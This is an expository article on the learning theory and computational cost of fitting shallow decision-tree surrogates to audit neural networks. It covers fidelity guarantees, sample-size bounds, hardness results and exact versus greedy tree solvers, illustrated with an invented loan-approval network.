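# Computational limits of learning shallow decision trees as surrogates for auditing neural networks

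## Surrogate trees, fidelity and agnostic learning

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends in an answer. A neural network computes its answer by passing the input through thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow that calculation by eye. An auditor who wants to know how a network decides can fit a small decision tree to the network's outputs and read this simpler model, called a *surrogate*, instead. Researchers have extracted surrogate trees from networks since the 1990s. Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can infer from examples and what resources it needs to do so. It addresses how good a substitute the tree is and how much computation it takes to find a good one.

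Lending is a natural case because applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted on knowing why a lender refused credit, as SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out in a white paper. Those reasons are hard to give when a score depends on hundreds of interacting variables. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) lists credit-risk evaluation, medicine and traffic control among the fields where people already extract trees from networks.

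Suppose, then, that a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. An application consists of 100 yes-or-no features, and the output is "approve" or "refuse". An auditor fits this (invented) tree to the network's decisions:

- Missed a payment in the past year?
  - Yes. Debt above 40% of income?
    - Yes: refuse.
    - No. Two years or more in the current job? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.
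  - No. Debt above 40% of income?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes. Owns a home? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.

The *depth* d of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to an answer. Its *size* s is the number of leaves, the end points that give the answers. The loan tree has depth 3 and size 6. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so depth 3 allows 8 and depth 10 allows 1,024. A tree with 1,024 leaves would be unreadable to the auditor, like the network it stands in for. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) ties a tree's interpretability directly to its depth and size. TREPAN, an early extraction algorithm, capped tree size for this reason. Its designers, Craven and Shavlik, noted in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that a close match to a network may require a very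 large tree, and they limited theirs to 15 questions, the number in a complete tree of depth 4.

### Fidelity

Write f for the network, T for the tree and D for the probability distribution of the inputs that matter to the audit, such as the bank's applicants. The *fidelity* of T is the probability that tree and network give the same output on an input x from D:

fidelity(T) = Pr[T(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from D.

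The *error* of T is one minus its fidelity. Ozaki and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is a probability, from the rate of agreement on a particular set of examples, which experimenters can observe. For instance, Craven and Shavlik reported agreement of 85.7% to 95.9% on the test examples of four data sets.

Fidelity depends on the distribution D. A tree that matches the network on last year's applicants may not match it on next year's. If D makes each of the 100 features an independent coin flip, almost every application drawn from it is one that nobody would submit. Fidelity is also an average, so it can hide disagreement on a small group. Suppose the loan tree has fidelity 0.94 and self-employed people make up 5% of applicants. The tree could disagree with the network on every one of them, because it disagrees on 6% of applicants overall. An auditor who cares about the self-employed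 has to measure fidelity on them separately.

A surrogate with high fidelity to a network can still predict the data poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple linear surrogates to regression networks and found that a surrogate could have high fidelity yet fail to recover the predictive gains that set the network apart. In several cases the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. For an audit, this is more a limit on interpretation than a defect, because the auditor wants to know what the network does, including its mistakes. The loan tree, for example, describes whom the network approves but is poor evidence about who repays.

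### Why an audit is agnostic

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model of learning from examples, the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, in 1984. Servedio (2025) surveys it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. A learner receives labeled examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn independently from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. In the basic model it must do so for every D, a requirement called *distribution-free* learning. The model also includes the promise that f belongs to a class of functions the learner knows in advance. If the class is the trees of depth d, the promise means that some tree of depth d matches the network exactly on D, which is called the *realizable case*.

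An auditor cannot assume that a network equals some shallow tree. A depth-3 tree contains at most seven questions, so it can use at most seven of the 100 features, and it cannot equal a network whose decisions on real applicants depend on more. Ozaki and colleagues make this assumption for their own theorem but call it rather strong in practice. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 clinical models using only queries. The surrogates' log-odds were off by 0.126 on average, but by 0.269 for the neural networks, the largest error among the four kinds of model, although the researchers had expected models built from trees to be the hardest to describe. The experiment did not limit the surrogates' depth, so it is only loose evidence about shallow trees, though a limit is unlikely to have made the match closer.

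*Agnostic learning* makes no assumption about how well a tree of depth d can match the network. Let opt be the smallest error that any such tree achieves against the network on D. An agnostic learner must output a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε, for any value of opt and without knowing it beforehand. If the best depth-3 tree disagrees with the loan network on 8% of applicants and ε is 0.02, the learner may return any tree that disagrees on at most 10%. If opt is 0.30, a tree with 30% error fully meets the requirement, even though it would be of little use to the auditor.

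Learning can take much more computation without the promise of realizability. The simplest rules have the form "approve if all of these conditions hold". In the realizable case, as Servedio explains, a learner can start with every possible condition and delete each one that some approved applicant fails. The remaining conditions form a rule consistent with all the examples, and the computation is trivial. But if the network makes exceptions, a single approved applicant who fails a condition that otherwise always matters will cause the algorithm to delete that condition permanently. For the agnostic version of this problem, the fastest distribution-free algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time that grows roughly as n raised to the power √n, where n is the number of features.

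### Access to the network and form of the output

Auditors differ in their access to the network. One may have only *random examples*, a file of past applications with the network's decisions. Another may be able to run the network on any application she makes up; learning theorists call each run a *membership query*, or query. A third may have the *full weights*, which completely describe f. *The Complexity of Learning Decision Trees* (Koch, 2025) presents learning with queries as the natural model for turning a neural network into a tree. It treats full knowledge separately, with an algorithm that receives an explicit description of the function and a program that generates inputs from D.

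Queries can make learning much faster. Suppose that the loan network depends on only k of its 100 features, which makes it a *k-junta*. The auditor has one approved and one refused application. In one of them, she changes half of the features on which the two differ to match the other, then runs the network on the result. The new application gets a different decision from one of the original two and differs from that one in only about half as many features. Repeating this step with that pair isolates a single feature that matters in at most seven rounds. She cannot construct these intermediate applications if she has only random examples. For that setting, Servedio reports no distribution-free algorithm for learning juntas that beats the brute-force time of about n^k, where n is the number of features. Queries reduce the time to polynomial in n and 2^k.

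A *proper* learner must output a member of the class it is learning, here a tree of the stated depth, while an *improper* learner may output any function that can be evaluated quickly. Improper learners are often faster, but their output may be a large polynomial or a vote among thousands of rules, which an auditor would struggle to read. Koch also treats properness as central to the practical problem, because people run these algorithms to get a tree.

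### Three guarantees

An auditor who has a tree in hand might want to certify any of the following.

(a) This tree's fidelity is at least a stated value, say 0.93.

(b) No tree of the same depth does much better: the best one has fidelity at most ε higher.

(c) Tree and network agree on every input.

Guarantee (a) concerns one tree, while (b) compares it with every other tree of the same depth, and neither implies the other. Suppose the bank provides a depth-3 tree that has no question about postcode and has fidelity 0.90, while another depth-3 tree, whose first question is about postcode, reaches 0.97. The bank's tree passes (a) at 0.90, but only a test of (b) would show the auditor that a more accurate and less flattering tree exists. Conversely, a tree with fidelity 0.70 can satisfy (b). The auditor then knows that the match is poor because the network's decisions are too complicated for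 any tree of that depth, not because the search failed, and a regulator could reasonably act on that finding.

Guarantee (c) is much stronger. It covers even applications that no one has ever submitted, so D is irrelevant. Vidal and Ferry make the same distinction between *empirical* surrogates, which agree with the original on a finite set of inputs, and *faithful* ones, which reproduce it everywhere or throughout some region of interest. A program can easily check whether two decision trees compute the same function by comparing them leaf by leaf, but checking a single tree against an ensemble, a model that combines the votes of many trees, is already NP-hard (defined below).

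### Examples are cheap

To measure the fidelity of one fixed tree, the auditor draws m applications from D, runs both tree and network on each, and records the share on which they agree. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent trials, limits the chance that this share misses the true fidelity by t or more:

Pr[miss by at least t] ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which means m ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2t²). With t = 0.01 this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 applications. If the tree and the network agree on 94% of them, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the fidelity lies between 0.93 and 0.95. The formula does not depend on the number of features, the size of the network or the method that produced the tree, so guarantee (a) requires about 18,400 runs of the network for any tree. Smaller test sets give wider margins.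 For the heart-disease data that Craven and Shavlik used, which had 303 examples, the margin is nearly eight percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the auditor fixed the tree before drawing the sample. If she tries many trees on the same sample and keeps the best, that tree may have scored well by chance. She can either test it on a fresh sample or make the first sample large enough that, with high probability, every tree in the class scores close to its true fidelity. Guarantee (b) requires the second option, which relies on the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

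A complete depth-3 tree has seven questions and eight leaves. With 100 features to choose from for each question and two possible answers at each leaf, there are at most 100^7 × 2^8 = 2.56 × 10^16 such trees. (Shallower trees are included, since one can pad them with idle questions.) If each tree may mislead with probability at most 0.05 divided by that number, the chance that any of them misleads is at most 0.05. The requirement becomes

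m ≥ [ln(2.56 × 10^16) + ln(2/0.05)] / (2 × 0.01²) = (37.78 + 3.69) / 0.0002 ≈ 207,000.

A class of 25 million billion trees thus needs only about eleven times as many examples as a single tree, because the number of trees enters through its logarithm. More features or more depth raise the figure slowly:

| Trees whose fidelity must be right to within 0.01 | Number of trees (at most) | Examples needed |
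|---|---|---|
| One fixed tree | 1 | 18,400 |
| All of depth 3, 100 features | 2.56 × 10^16 | 207,000 |
| All of depth 3, 1,000 features | 2.56 × 10^23 | 288,000 |
| All of depth 5, 100 features | 4.3 × 10^71 | 843,000 |

With 207,000 examples, the auditor can in principle get guarantee (b) by picking the depth-3 tree that agrees with the network most often on the sample. This tree's true fidelity is at most 0.01 below its measured fidelity. Its measured fidelity is at least as high as that of the best tree, which is at most 0.01 below the best tree's true fidelity. So the chosen tree's true fidelity is within 0.02 of the best tree's (ε = 0.02). In the realizable case, she would need only about 4,100 examples for an error of at most 0.01, by the formula Servedio gives for a hypothesis that fits every example, m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

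The network labels the examples itself, so the auditor needs only enough independent applications from the right distribution. A large lender has 207,000 on file, but a small one may have too few. No such sample can provide guarantee (c). If the tree and the network agree on all of 18,400 random applications, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about one applicant in 6,000. But there are 2^100 possible applications, and she would almost certainly miss a rule that the network applies to one rare combination of features.

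### The price of search

One step in the argument for guarantee (b), "she picks the depth-3 tree that agrees with the network most often", needs no additional data, but it does need a search through 2.56 × 10^16 candidates. Checking them one at a time, at a billion a second, would take most of a year. Servedio notes that a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the class size is always enough, even for classes as rich as all circuits of moderate size, but that finding a hypothesis that fits them can be very hard. The remaining question is how much computation the search requires and how that grows with n and d.

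Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, which means it takes at most some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³ steps. An algorithm that takes exponential time, such as 2^n steps, quickly becomes impractical as n grows, and at n = 100 it needs more than 10^30 steps. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. NP includes thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm despite decades of effort. Most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

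Nobody has proved that conjecture, so hardness results for learning are *conditional lower bounds*, which show that if a certain problem is hard, then learning is hard too. The condition is unavoidable because, as Servedio observes, if P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could find a hypothesis that fits the examples for any reasonable class, and together with the sample-size formula that would make learning easy. The proofs work by *reduction*, which translates any instance of the hard problem into a learning task, so that a fast learner would solve the hard problem quickly.

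Servedio's own illustration concerns rules with three lists of conditions, where an application passes if it satisfies everything on at least one list. The hard problem is to color the points of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Give each point a feature. For each point, write down an approved application with a 0 for that point's feature and 1s elsewhere; for each line, write down a refused application with 0s at its two ends. If a valid coloring exists, make one list per color and have it require a 1 for every point of a *different* color. A red point's application then passes the red list, and no line's application passes any list, because its two ends never share a color. Conversely, any three lists that fit the examples give a valid coloring. A fast learner that must output a three-list rule would therefore solve three-coloring, which is NP-hard.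 (Since learners may use randomness, the exact assumption is that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems either.)

Yet the same three-list rules are easy to learn *improperly*. Each rule can be multiplied out into a long series of requirements of the form "at least one of these three conditions holds", and an algorithm can learn rules of that form in polynomial time, so the hardness came from the required format. An auditor who needs a tree can't avoid the hardness this way, because an improper learner may output something other than a tree.

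Other lower bounds also hold against improper learners. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) assumes that no algorithm can solve *learning with errors*, a problem about noisy equations on which much of modern cryptography rests, within a certain subexponential time. Under this assumption, no learner, proper or improper, can learn trees with up to n leaves from random examples in polynomial time, even in the realizable case, where opt is zero. An agnostic learner must also handle the realizable case, so the bound applies to audits that rely on random examples. A lower bound that holds for auditors who have the network's weights also holds for auditors with less access, because anyone with the weights can answer queries, and anyone who can query the network and sample from D can produce labeled examples. A lower bound for auditors with less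 access need not hold for those with more, so Vardi's bound leaves open what auditors can learn efficiently with queries.

Koch states that all his lower bounds are conditional and lists the hypotheses behind them. If one of those hypotheses is false, the bounds that depend on it lose their support. Even if the hypotheses hold, the bounds describe only the worst case and how difficulty grows with problem size. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems are not necessarily intractable in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have together made the best solvers for one broad family of these problems a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. It may therefore be feasible to compute the best depth-3 tree for one bank's network, even if no algorithm can guarantee this for every network as the depth and the number of features grow.

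## Searching every tree of a given depth

With 100 yes-or-no features, an auditor can search all trees of depth 2 in a couple of seconds. *Theory and applications of agnostic PAC-learning with small decision trees* (Auer, Holte and Maass, 1995) describes an algorithm for this called T2. It tries each feature as the root question, which divides the examples into a "yes" group and a "no" group. Within each group it tries every feature as the second question, gives each leaf the majority label of its examples, and counts the errors. It keeps the second question with the fewest errors in each group and adds the two error counts. The root with the lowest total gives the best two-level tree for the sample. For n features and m examples, this takes about m·n² steps, or 2 billion when n = 100 and m = 200,000.

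T2 also accepts features with more than two values. *T3* (Tjortjis and Keane, 2002) explains that T2 gives a discrete feature one branch per value, splits a numeric feature into intervals, and adds a branch for missing values.

T2 returns the two-level tree with the fewest errors on the sample, so by the argument behind guarantee (b) it is an agnostic learner for every distribution. Numeric features allow infinitely many thresholds, so the auditor can no longer calculate the sample size by counting trees. Auer and colleagues therefore bounded the *VC dimension* of trees of limited depth. This is the largest number of inputs that trees in the class can label in every possible way, and it replaces the logarithm of the number of trees. Darnstädt, Ries and Simon (2015) point out that minimizing errors on a sample is intractable for many classes, and they cite two-level trees among the simple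 rules that still do well on benchmark data.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how accurate these trees are. Auer and colleagues compared T2 with C4.5, a popular program that builds trees of any depth, on 15 real datasets. They reported little or no loss in predictive power on most of them, and often a lower error where the features were numeric. Tjortjis and Keane read the same results less favorably, noting that T2 was more accurate on 5 of the 15 and that C4.5 was 4% more accurate on average. When they repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets, T2 was more accurate on one and tied on another.

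Auditors can also learn from datasets where T2 does worse than other methods. On a chess dataset, T2's tree had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 6.8% for T3, which extends T2 to depth 3, and 0.5% for a C4.5 tree with 53 nodes. Because T2's search is exhaustive, its high error shows that two questions per case are too few, rather than that the search failed. Auer and colleagues recommend T2 as a diagnostic tool for this purpose.

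### The recursion for any depth

The same idea works at any depth. Once the root question is fixed, every example goes to one side or the other, and the questions asked on one side have no effect on the errors made on the other. The search can therefore optimize the two subtrees separately. Write E(S, d) for the smallest number of errors that any tree of depth d makes on a sample S. Then

E(S, 0) = the number of examples in S with the rarer label,

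E(S, d) = the minimum, over all features i, of E(S₀, d − 1) + E(S₁, d − 1),

where S₀ and S₁ are the examples in S with xᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) contains a formal proof that this recursion finds an optimal tree.

The cost follows from the same equations. There are n choices for the root. Each produces two groups that together contain m examples, so a step that goes through both groups costs about m. Every further level multiplies the work by n again, and the total is about m·n^d. Listing the trees one at a time is far worse: at depth 3 the recursion reduces the exponent of n from 7 to 3. For n = 100, m = 200,000 and a billion steps a second, it gives these times:

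| Depth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 2 × 10^11 | 200 seconds |
| 4 | 2 × 10^13 | 5.6 hours |
| 5 | 2 × 10^15 | 23 days |
| 6 | 2 × 10^17 | 6 years |

The depth-3 search now takes a little over three minutes, whereas listing every tree would have taken most of a year. Each additional level multiplies the running time by 100, so searching one level deeper in the same time requires 100 times as much hardware. Different processors can work on different root features, so 100 processors would finish depth 5 in 5.6 hours and depth 6 in 23 days.

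Adding features increases the running time more than adding examples does. With 1,000 features, depth 3 takes 2.3 days and depth 4 takes 6 years. The running time is only proportional to the number of examples, though that number should also grow with depth. At depth 5, guarantee (b) requires 843,000 examples, which would increase the 23 days to 98.

*A Fast Way to Produce Optimal Fixed-Depth Decision Trees*, by Farhangfar, Greiner and Zinkevich, shortens the search at the last level by making the naive Bayes assumption that features are independent of one another once the label is known. The best final question then depends only on how probable each label is after the earlier answers, so a program can work it out in advance. In an audit, the label is the network's decision, and there is little reason to expect features such as income and debt to be independent among the applicants a network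 approves.

### Numeric features

So far every feature has had two values. Income has thousands, and a tree can split on "is income at most t?" for any threshold t. Thresholds between the same two neighboring values split the sample identically, so only one is needed per gap, but there can still be nearly as many gaps as examples. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) counts these thresholds for 16 public datasets. The Magic dataset has 19,020 examples and ten numeric features, which produce 146,815 different yes-or-no questions. With n = 146,815, the recursion would take about 1,900 years at depth 3.

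Sorting the examples removes part of this computation. If they are in order of income, raising the threshold by one step moves one example from one side to the other, and the program only updates two counts. One pass through the sorted examples therefore tests every threshold on a feature at the bottom level. For Magic, this reduces the search time from 1,900 years to at most 47 days.

Many programs instead allow only a few thresholds per feature, for example ten evenly spaced quantiles. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) chooses them by training a large ensemble of trees and keeping the thresholds that the ensemble relies on. Brita and colleagues found that this left 198 questions for Magic, few enough for the plain recursion to finish depth 3 in two and a half minutes, with no loss of test accuracy. On another dataset, Segment, 34 questions remained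 and accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.8%. An auditor who limits the thresholds this way can still obtain guarantee (b), but only against other trees that use the same thresholds. If a network refuses everyone with an income below 31,400 and the nearest permitted threshold is 35,000, her search misses a better tree that splits at 31,400.

### Caching and bounds

*Optimal-tree solvers* are programs that carry out the recursion while skipping some of its steps. A tree is optimal if no other tree within the size limit makes fewer errors on the sample. In an audit the network supplies the labels, so the optimal tree is the one that agrees with the network most often on the sample. DL8.5, GOSDT and MurTree, all from 2020, established this approach for yes-or-no features. It relies mainly on caching and bounds.

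*Caching* means storing the answer to each subproblem. The applicants who missed a payment and have high debt form the same group whichever question comes first, so the solver needs to find the best subtree for them only once. In a depth-5 search, the answers to four questions define each group that reaches the last question, and those four questions can come in 24 orders. Caching would therefore cut the 23 days to about one, but the solver would have to store results for up to 63 million groups.

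*Bounds* let a solver skip whole groups of trees, a technique called *branch and bound*. Suppose the best tree so far makes 700 errors. If the left side of a new root must make at least 700 errors, no choice of right side can bring the total below 700, so the solver skips every tree with that root.

A more powerful bound compares similar groups. Suppose that splitting the root at "income at most 30,000" leads to at least 900 errors, while the best tree found so far makes 700. Moving the threshold transfers some applicants from one side to the other, and each of them can lower the total by at most one. Any threshold that transfers 200 applicants or fewer therefore leads to at least 700 errors, so the solver can skip it. ConTree, the solver that Brita and colleagues built for numeric features, applies this idea in three ways, all of which preserve optimality. At depth 2, the most effective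 one eliminated an average of 99.6% of the calls to the routine that evaluates a split.

Some solvers limit the size of the tree with a penalty γ for every leaf instead of a fixed depth. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which led to GOSDT, balances accuracy against the number of leaves this way. The penalty provides another bound. Splitting a leaf adds at least γ in leaf penalties, so the split cannot improve the objective if the leaf's errors contribute less than γ. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) applies the bound to trees in which a leaf may pass its inputs to a black-box model, for a penalty. An auditor could use such a tree to separate the applicants for whom a few questions describe the network from those for whom they do not.

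Most recent solvers treat depth 2 as a special case, much as T2 did. ConTree's depth-2 routine goes through the sorted examples once per feature and finds the best second questions for both sides of a root split together, which made depth-2 searches 320 times faster on average. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) also reports a gain of several orders of magnitude from stopping the recursion at depth 2 instead of at single leaves. In its tests on datasets of 5,000 examples or more, the number of subproblems the solver had to open at depth 2 seemed to grow only logarithmically with the number of examples. If that pattern held at greater depths, an auditor could use large samples with little extra computation, but the measurements cover only depth 2.

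### Measured run times

Brita and colleagues gave ConTree up to four hours per run on their 16 datasets. It found and proved the optimal tree for all 16 at depths 2 and 3, for 12 at depth 4, for 8 at depth 5 and for 7 at depth 6. These are its times, in seconds, on five of them:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 720 | 7 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 65 | 1,199 | 180 |
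| Segment | 1,848 | 18 | 0.1 | 2 | 191 | 3,715 | 483 |
| Skin | 196,045 | 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 211 | 1,705 | over 4 hours |
| Avila | 10,430 | 10 | 0.1 | 24 | 4,195 | over 4 hours | over 4 hours |
| Magic | 15,216 | 10 | 0.3 | 60 | over 4 hours | over 4 hours | over 4 hours |

Bounds and caching have cut the search time for Magic at depth 3 from 47 days to a minute, but adding one more level still often multiplies the time by ten to a hundred or more. Older solvers reached their limit sooner. Quant-BnB, from 2022, took 4,451 seconds on Avila at depth 3, and its paper advises against using it on deeper trees.

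ConTree solved Raisin and Segment faster at depth 6 than at depth 5. A depth-6 tree fits every example in Segment, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds a tree without errors. On all seven datasets that ConTree solved at depth 6, the optimal tree classified at least 99.6% of the training examples correctly, so these datasets were close to the realizable case. Finding the optimal tree is likely to be harder for a network that shallow trees match on 90% of applicants, because the solver's bounds must rule out trees with slightly fewer errors than the best tree, which already makes many.

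Solvers have continued to improve since then, at least for yes-or-no features. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) replaces the recursion with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that general software can solve very quickly. Its method proved a tree optimal in 85 of 88 test settings, compared with 77 for the established solver STreeD, and was about 22 times faster on the settings that both solved. At depth 5, the program found good trees but still had difficulty proving that they were optimal.

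### Stopping early

Brita and colleagues saw the same pattern when they followed ConTree's depth-4 searches over time. On three of the four datasets they plotted, the solver found a good tree early and spent most of its time on the proof of optimality. An auditor needs that proof only for guarantee (b), which is a claim about all the trees she did not choose. For guarantee (a), she can measure the fidelity of any tree on a fresh sample.

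A branch-and-bound search that stops early can still limit how much better any other tree could be. As it runs, the search can keep two numbers: the error rate U of the best tree so far, and a rate L that no tree of this depth can beat on the sample. The difference between them is the *optimality gap*. Suppose the auditor has 207,000 examples and stops a depth-3 search when U is 8% and L is 7%. Another depth-3 tree could do better on the sample by at most one percentage point. Adding 0.01 of sampling error for each of the two trees, she can state that no depth-3 tree has a fidelity more than 0.03 above hers. Finishing the search would have reduced this figure to 0.02.

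A gap can also be too wide to be useful. Brita and colleagues gave four hours to OCT, which uses a general-purpose integer-programming solver for the whole problem, and the gap at depth 2 was still 100% on 11 of the 16 datasets. By the usual definition for such solvers, this means that L was still zero, so the solver had not ruled out a perfect tree.

With ConTree, the auditor can choose the gap in advance, and the solver prunes everything that could not improve the result by more than that. At depth 4, allowing a gap of 1% of the examples cut the run time from over four hours to 191 seconds on the Htru dataset and to 5,719 seconds on Magic. The solver finished on 15 of the 16 datasets at that depth. On Avila, the time fell only from 4,195 seconds to 3,237. Accepting the gap is worthwhile for many audits because the sampling error is of the same order.

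A solver that runs out of time can return a very poor tree. ConTree and DL8.5 optimize the left subtree of each split before the right, so an interrupted search may leave a lopsided tree. After four hours on the Bean dataset, ConTree's depth-5 tree had a training accuracy of 92.4% and its depth-6 tree only 73.7%, although every depth-5 tree also counts as a depth-6 tree. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) changes the search order to avoid this. Its version of ConTree, CA-ConTree, starts close to the tree that a quick heuristic would build, then allows one departure from the heuristic's choices, then two, and so on until it has covered every tree. With ten minutes per run at depth 6 on Bean, ConTree's tree had a test accuracy of 58.2% and CA-ConTree's had 90.8%. *A Generic Complete Anytime Beam Search for Optimal Decision Tree*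 (2025) changes DL8.5 in a similar way. Kiossou and colleagues still recommend the original ConTree for proving optimality on shallow trees, which is the auditor's problem in guarantee (b).

Other programs deliberately do not search every tree. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reports that choosing the locally best question harms a tree most near the root and very little near the leaves. Its algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly at the top of the tree and makes these local choices further down. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) presents a method that is exact only up to depth 2 and approximate beyond it. Both algorithms aim to find accurate trees at depths where exact solvers run out of time.

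### CART and C4.5

Most people who fit a decision tree use CART, from 1984, or C4.5, from 1993, instead of these solvers. Both programs are *greedy*, meaning that they choose the question that best separates the labels right away, never revise it, and repeat the procedure within each group. CART measures the separation by Gini impurity, the chance that two random members of a group have different labels, and C4.5 by the information gained about the label. Each level takes about m·n steps, so a depth-6 tree for 100 features and 200,000 examples takes about an eighth of a second instead of six years.

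Greedy choice fails when two features matter only in combination. Suppose half of all applicants own a home, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent. A network approves applicants who have one or the other, but not both. A tree of depth 2 describes this network perfectly. But half of the homeowners are approved, as are half of the other applicants, and the same is true of those with and without a guarantor. Neither question alone separates the labels, so a greedy program may well start with an irrelevant feature that correlates slightly with approval in the sample. T2 would find the right tree because it evaluates pairs of questions.

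Real data are usually less difficult than this. *Decision Tree Induction* (Murthy and Salzberg, 1995) compared greedy trees with optimal ones on thousands of synthetic datasets, and later researchers cite it for finding that greedy trees are larger on average. In the tests by Brita and colleagues, optimal depth-3 trees were on average 4.7% more accurate than CART's on new examples, but the difference varied widely between datasets. There was practically no difference on Htru and Rice, while on Segment CART reached 56.8% and the optimal tree 87.1%. A user can't tell from CART's output whether an optimal tree would be much more accurate.

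*On the boosting ability of top-down decision tree learning algorithms* does prove a guarantee for greedy trees, on the condition that at every node some available question predicts the label with error at most 1/2 − γ. CART and C4.5 then reach any desired error ε if the tree is large enough. For CART the size bound is (1/ε) raised to a power of order 1/(γ²ε²), so with γ and ε both equal to 0.1 the exponent is of the order of 10,000. No auditor could read a tree of that size. The homeowner example also violates the condition at the very first question. (Researchers have proved better bounds for a related greedy method when the inputs are uniformly random.)

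Koch describes both programs as heuristics that leave unknown how close the tree is to optimal, and says that small changes in the training examples can produce a very different tree. Two auditors with different samples from the same bank might therefore get trees with different first questions, and each might base an explanation of the network on that question. They could still measure the fidelity of both trees, but to learn how much better another tree might be, they would need a lower bound L from an exact solver, which applies to every tree of the given depth.

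### The Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm

A tree can be deep and still have few leaves. For example, a checklist of 30 questions in which "yes" always ends in a decision and "no" leads to the next question has only 31 leaves and is easy to read. But its depth is 30, and a search that takes m·n^30 steps is infeasible. In 1989 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published an algorithm whose running time depends on the number of leaves s instead of the depth. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives this running time as n^O(log s), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. The algorithm works for every distribution and needs only random examples, but it requires the realizable case.

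The algorithm searches by *rank*, a measure of how bushy a tree is. A single leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below the first question have different ranks, the tree's rank is the larger one. If both have rank r, the tree has rank r + 1. The checklist has rank 1 however long it is, because each question has a leaf on one side. The loan tree from the beginning has rank 2, because both of its subtrees have rank 1.

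A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves. To reach rank r, it must contain a question whose two subtrees both have rank r − 1. If each of these has at least 2^(r−1) leaves, the whole tree has at least 2^r, so the claim follows by induction. A tree with s leaves therefore has rank at most log₂ s. For example, a tree with 1,000 leaves has rank at most 9.

The core of the algorithm is a procedure Find(S, r), which returns a tree of rank at most r that fits every example in S, or reports that there is none:

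1. If all examples in S have the same label, return a leaf with that label. Otherwise, if r = 0, report failure.
2. Take a feature that divides S into two non-empty groups, and run Find with rank r − 1 on each group.
3. If both runs succeed, join the two trees under this feature and return the result.
4. If only one succeeds, run Find with the full rank r on the other group. If that succeeds, join the two trees and return the result. If it fails, report failure immediately, without trying any other feature.
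5. If both fail, go back to step 2 with the next feature. When no features remain, report failure.

The auditor runs Find with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it succeeds.

Step 5 is safe because two subtrees of rank r would make a tree of rank r + 1, so in a tree of rank r, at least one side of the root must have rank r − 1 or less. If neither group has such a tree, the feature cannot be the root. Most of the time savings come from step 4. A tree of rank r that fits all of S also fits every part of S, including the other group. If no tree of rank r fits the other group, then none fits S, whatever the root. The algorithm therefore never has to reconsider the first feature that works on one side.

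The running time depends on how often a search at rank r starts searches at rank r − 1. Each call at rank r tries up to n features, with two groups per feature that together contain at most m examples. It also makes at most one further call at rank r, on a group in which one more feature has a fixed value, so a chain of such calls has at most n links. This gives about n² pairs of searches at rank r − 1, so each unit of rank multiplies the work by n², and the total is about m·n^(2r). Since r is at most log₂ s, the total is at most about m·n^(2 log₂ s), which is n^O(log s) as long as m is not larger than that.

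The 30-question checklist has rank 1, so Find takes about m·n² steps, or two seconds for 100 features and 200,000 examples. The loan tree has rank 2, so Find could take m·n⁴ steps, or 5.6 hours, whereas the depth-3 search finds a tree at least as accurate in 200 seconds. Find is faster than searching every tree when the target tree is deep but has low rank, but a complete tree of depth d has rank d, which makes Find's bound n^(2d) instead of n^d.

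The algorithm may also return a tree that is hard to read. Blanc and colleagues call the algorithm *weakly proper* because it returns a decision tree, but one that can have as many as n^O(log s) leaves rather than s. With 100 features, a tree of rank 2 can have 5,051 leaves. The sample also has to grow with the rank. Simon proved in *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees* that the VC dimension of trees of rank at most r is the number of ways to choose r or fewer of the n features. With 100 features, this is 5,051 for rank 2 and 166,751 for rank 3.

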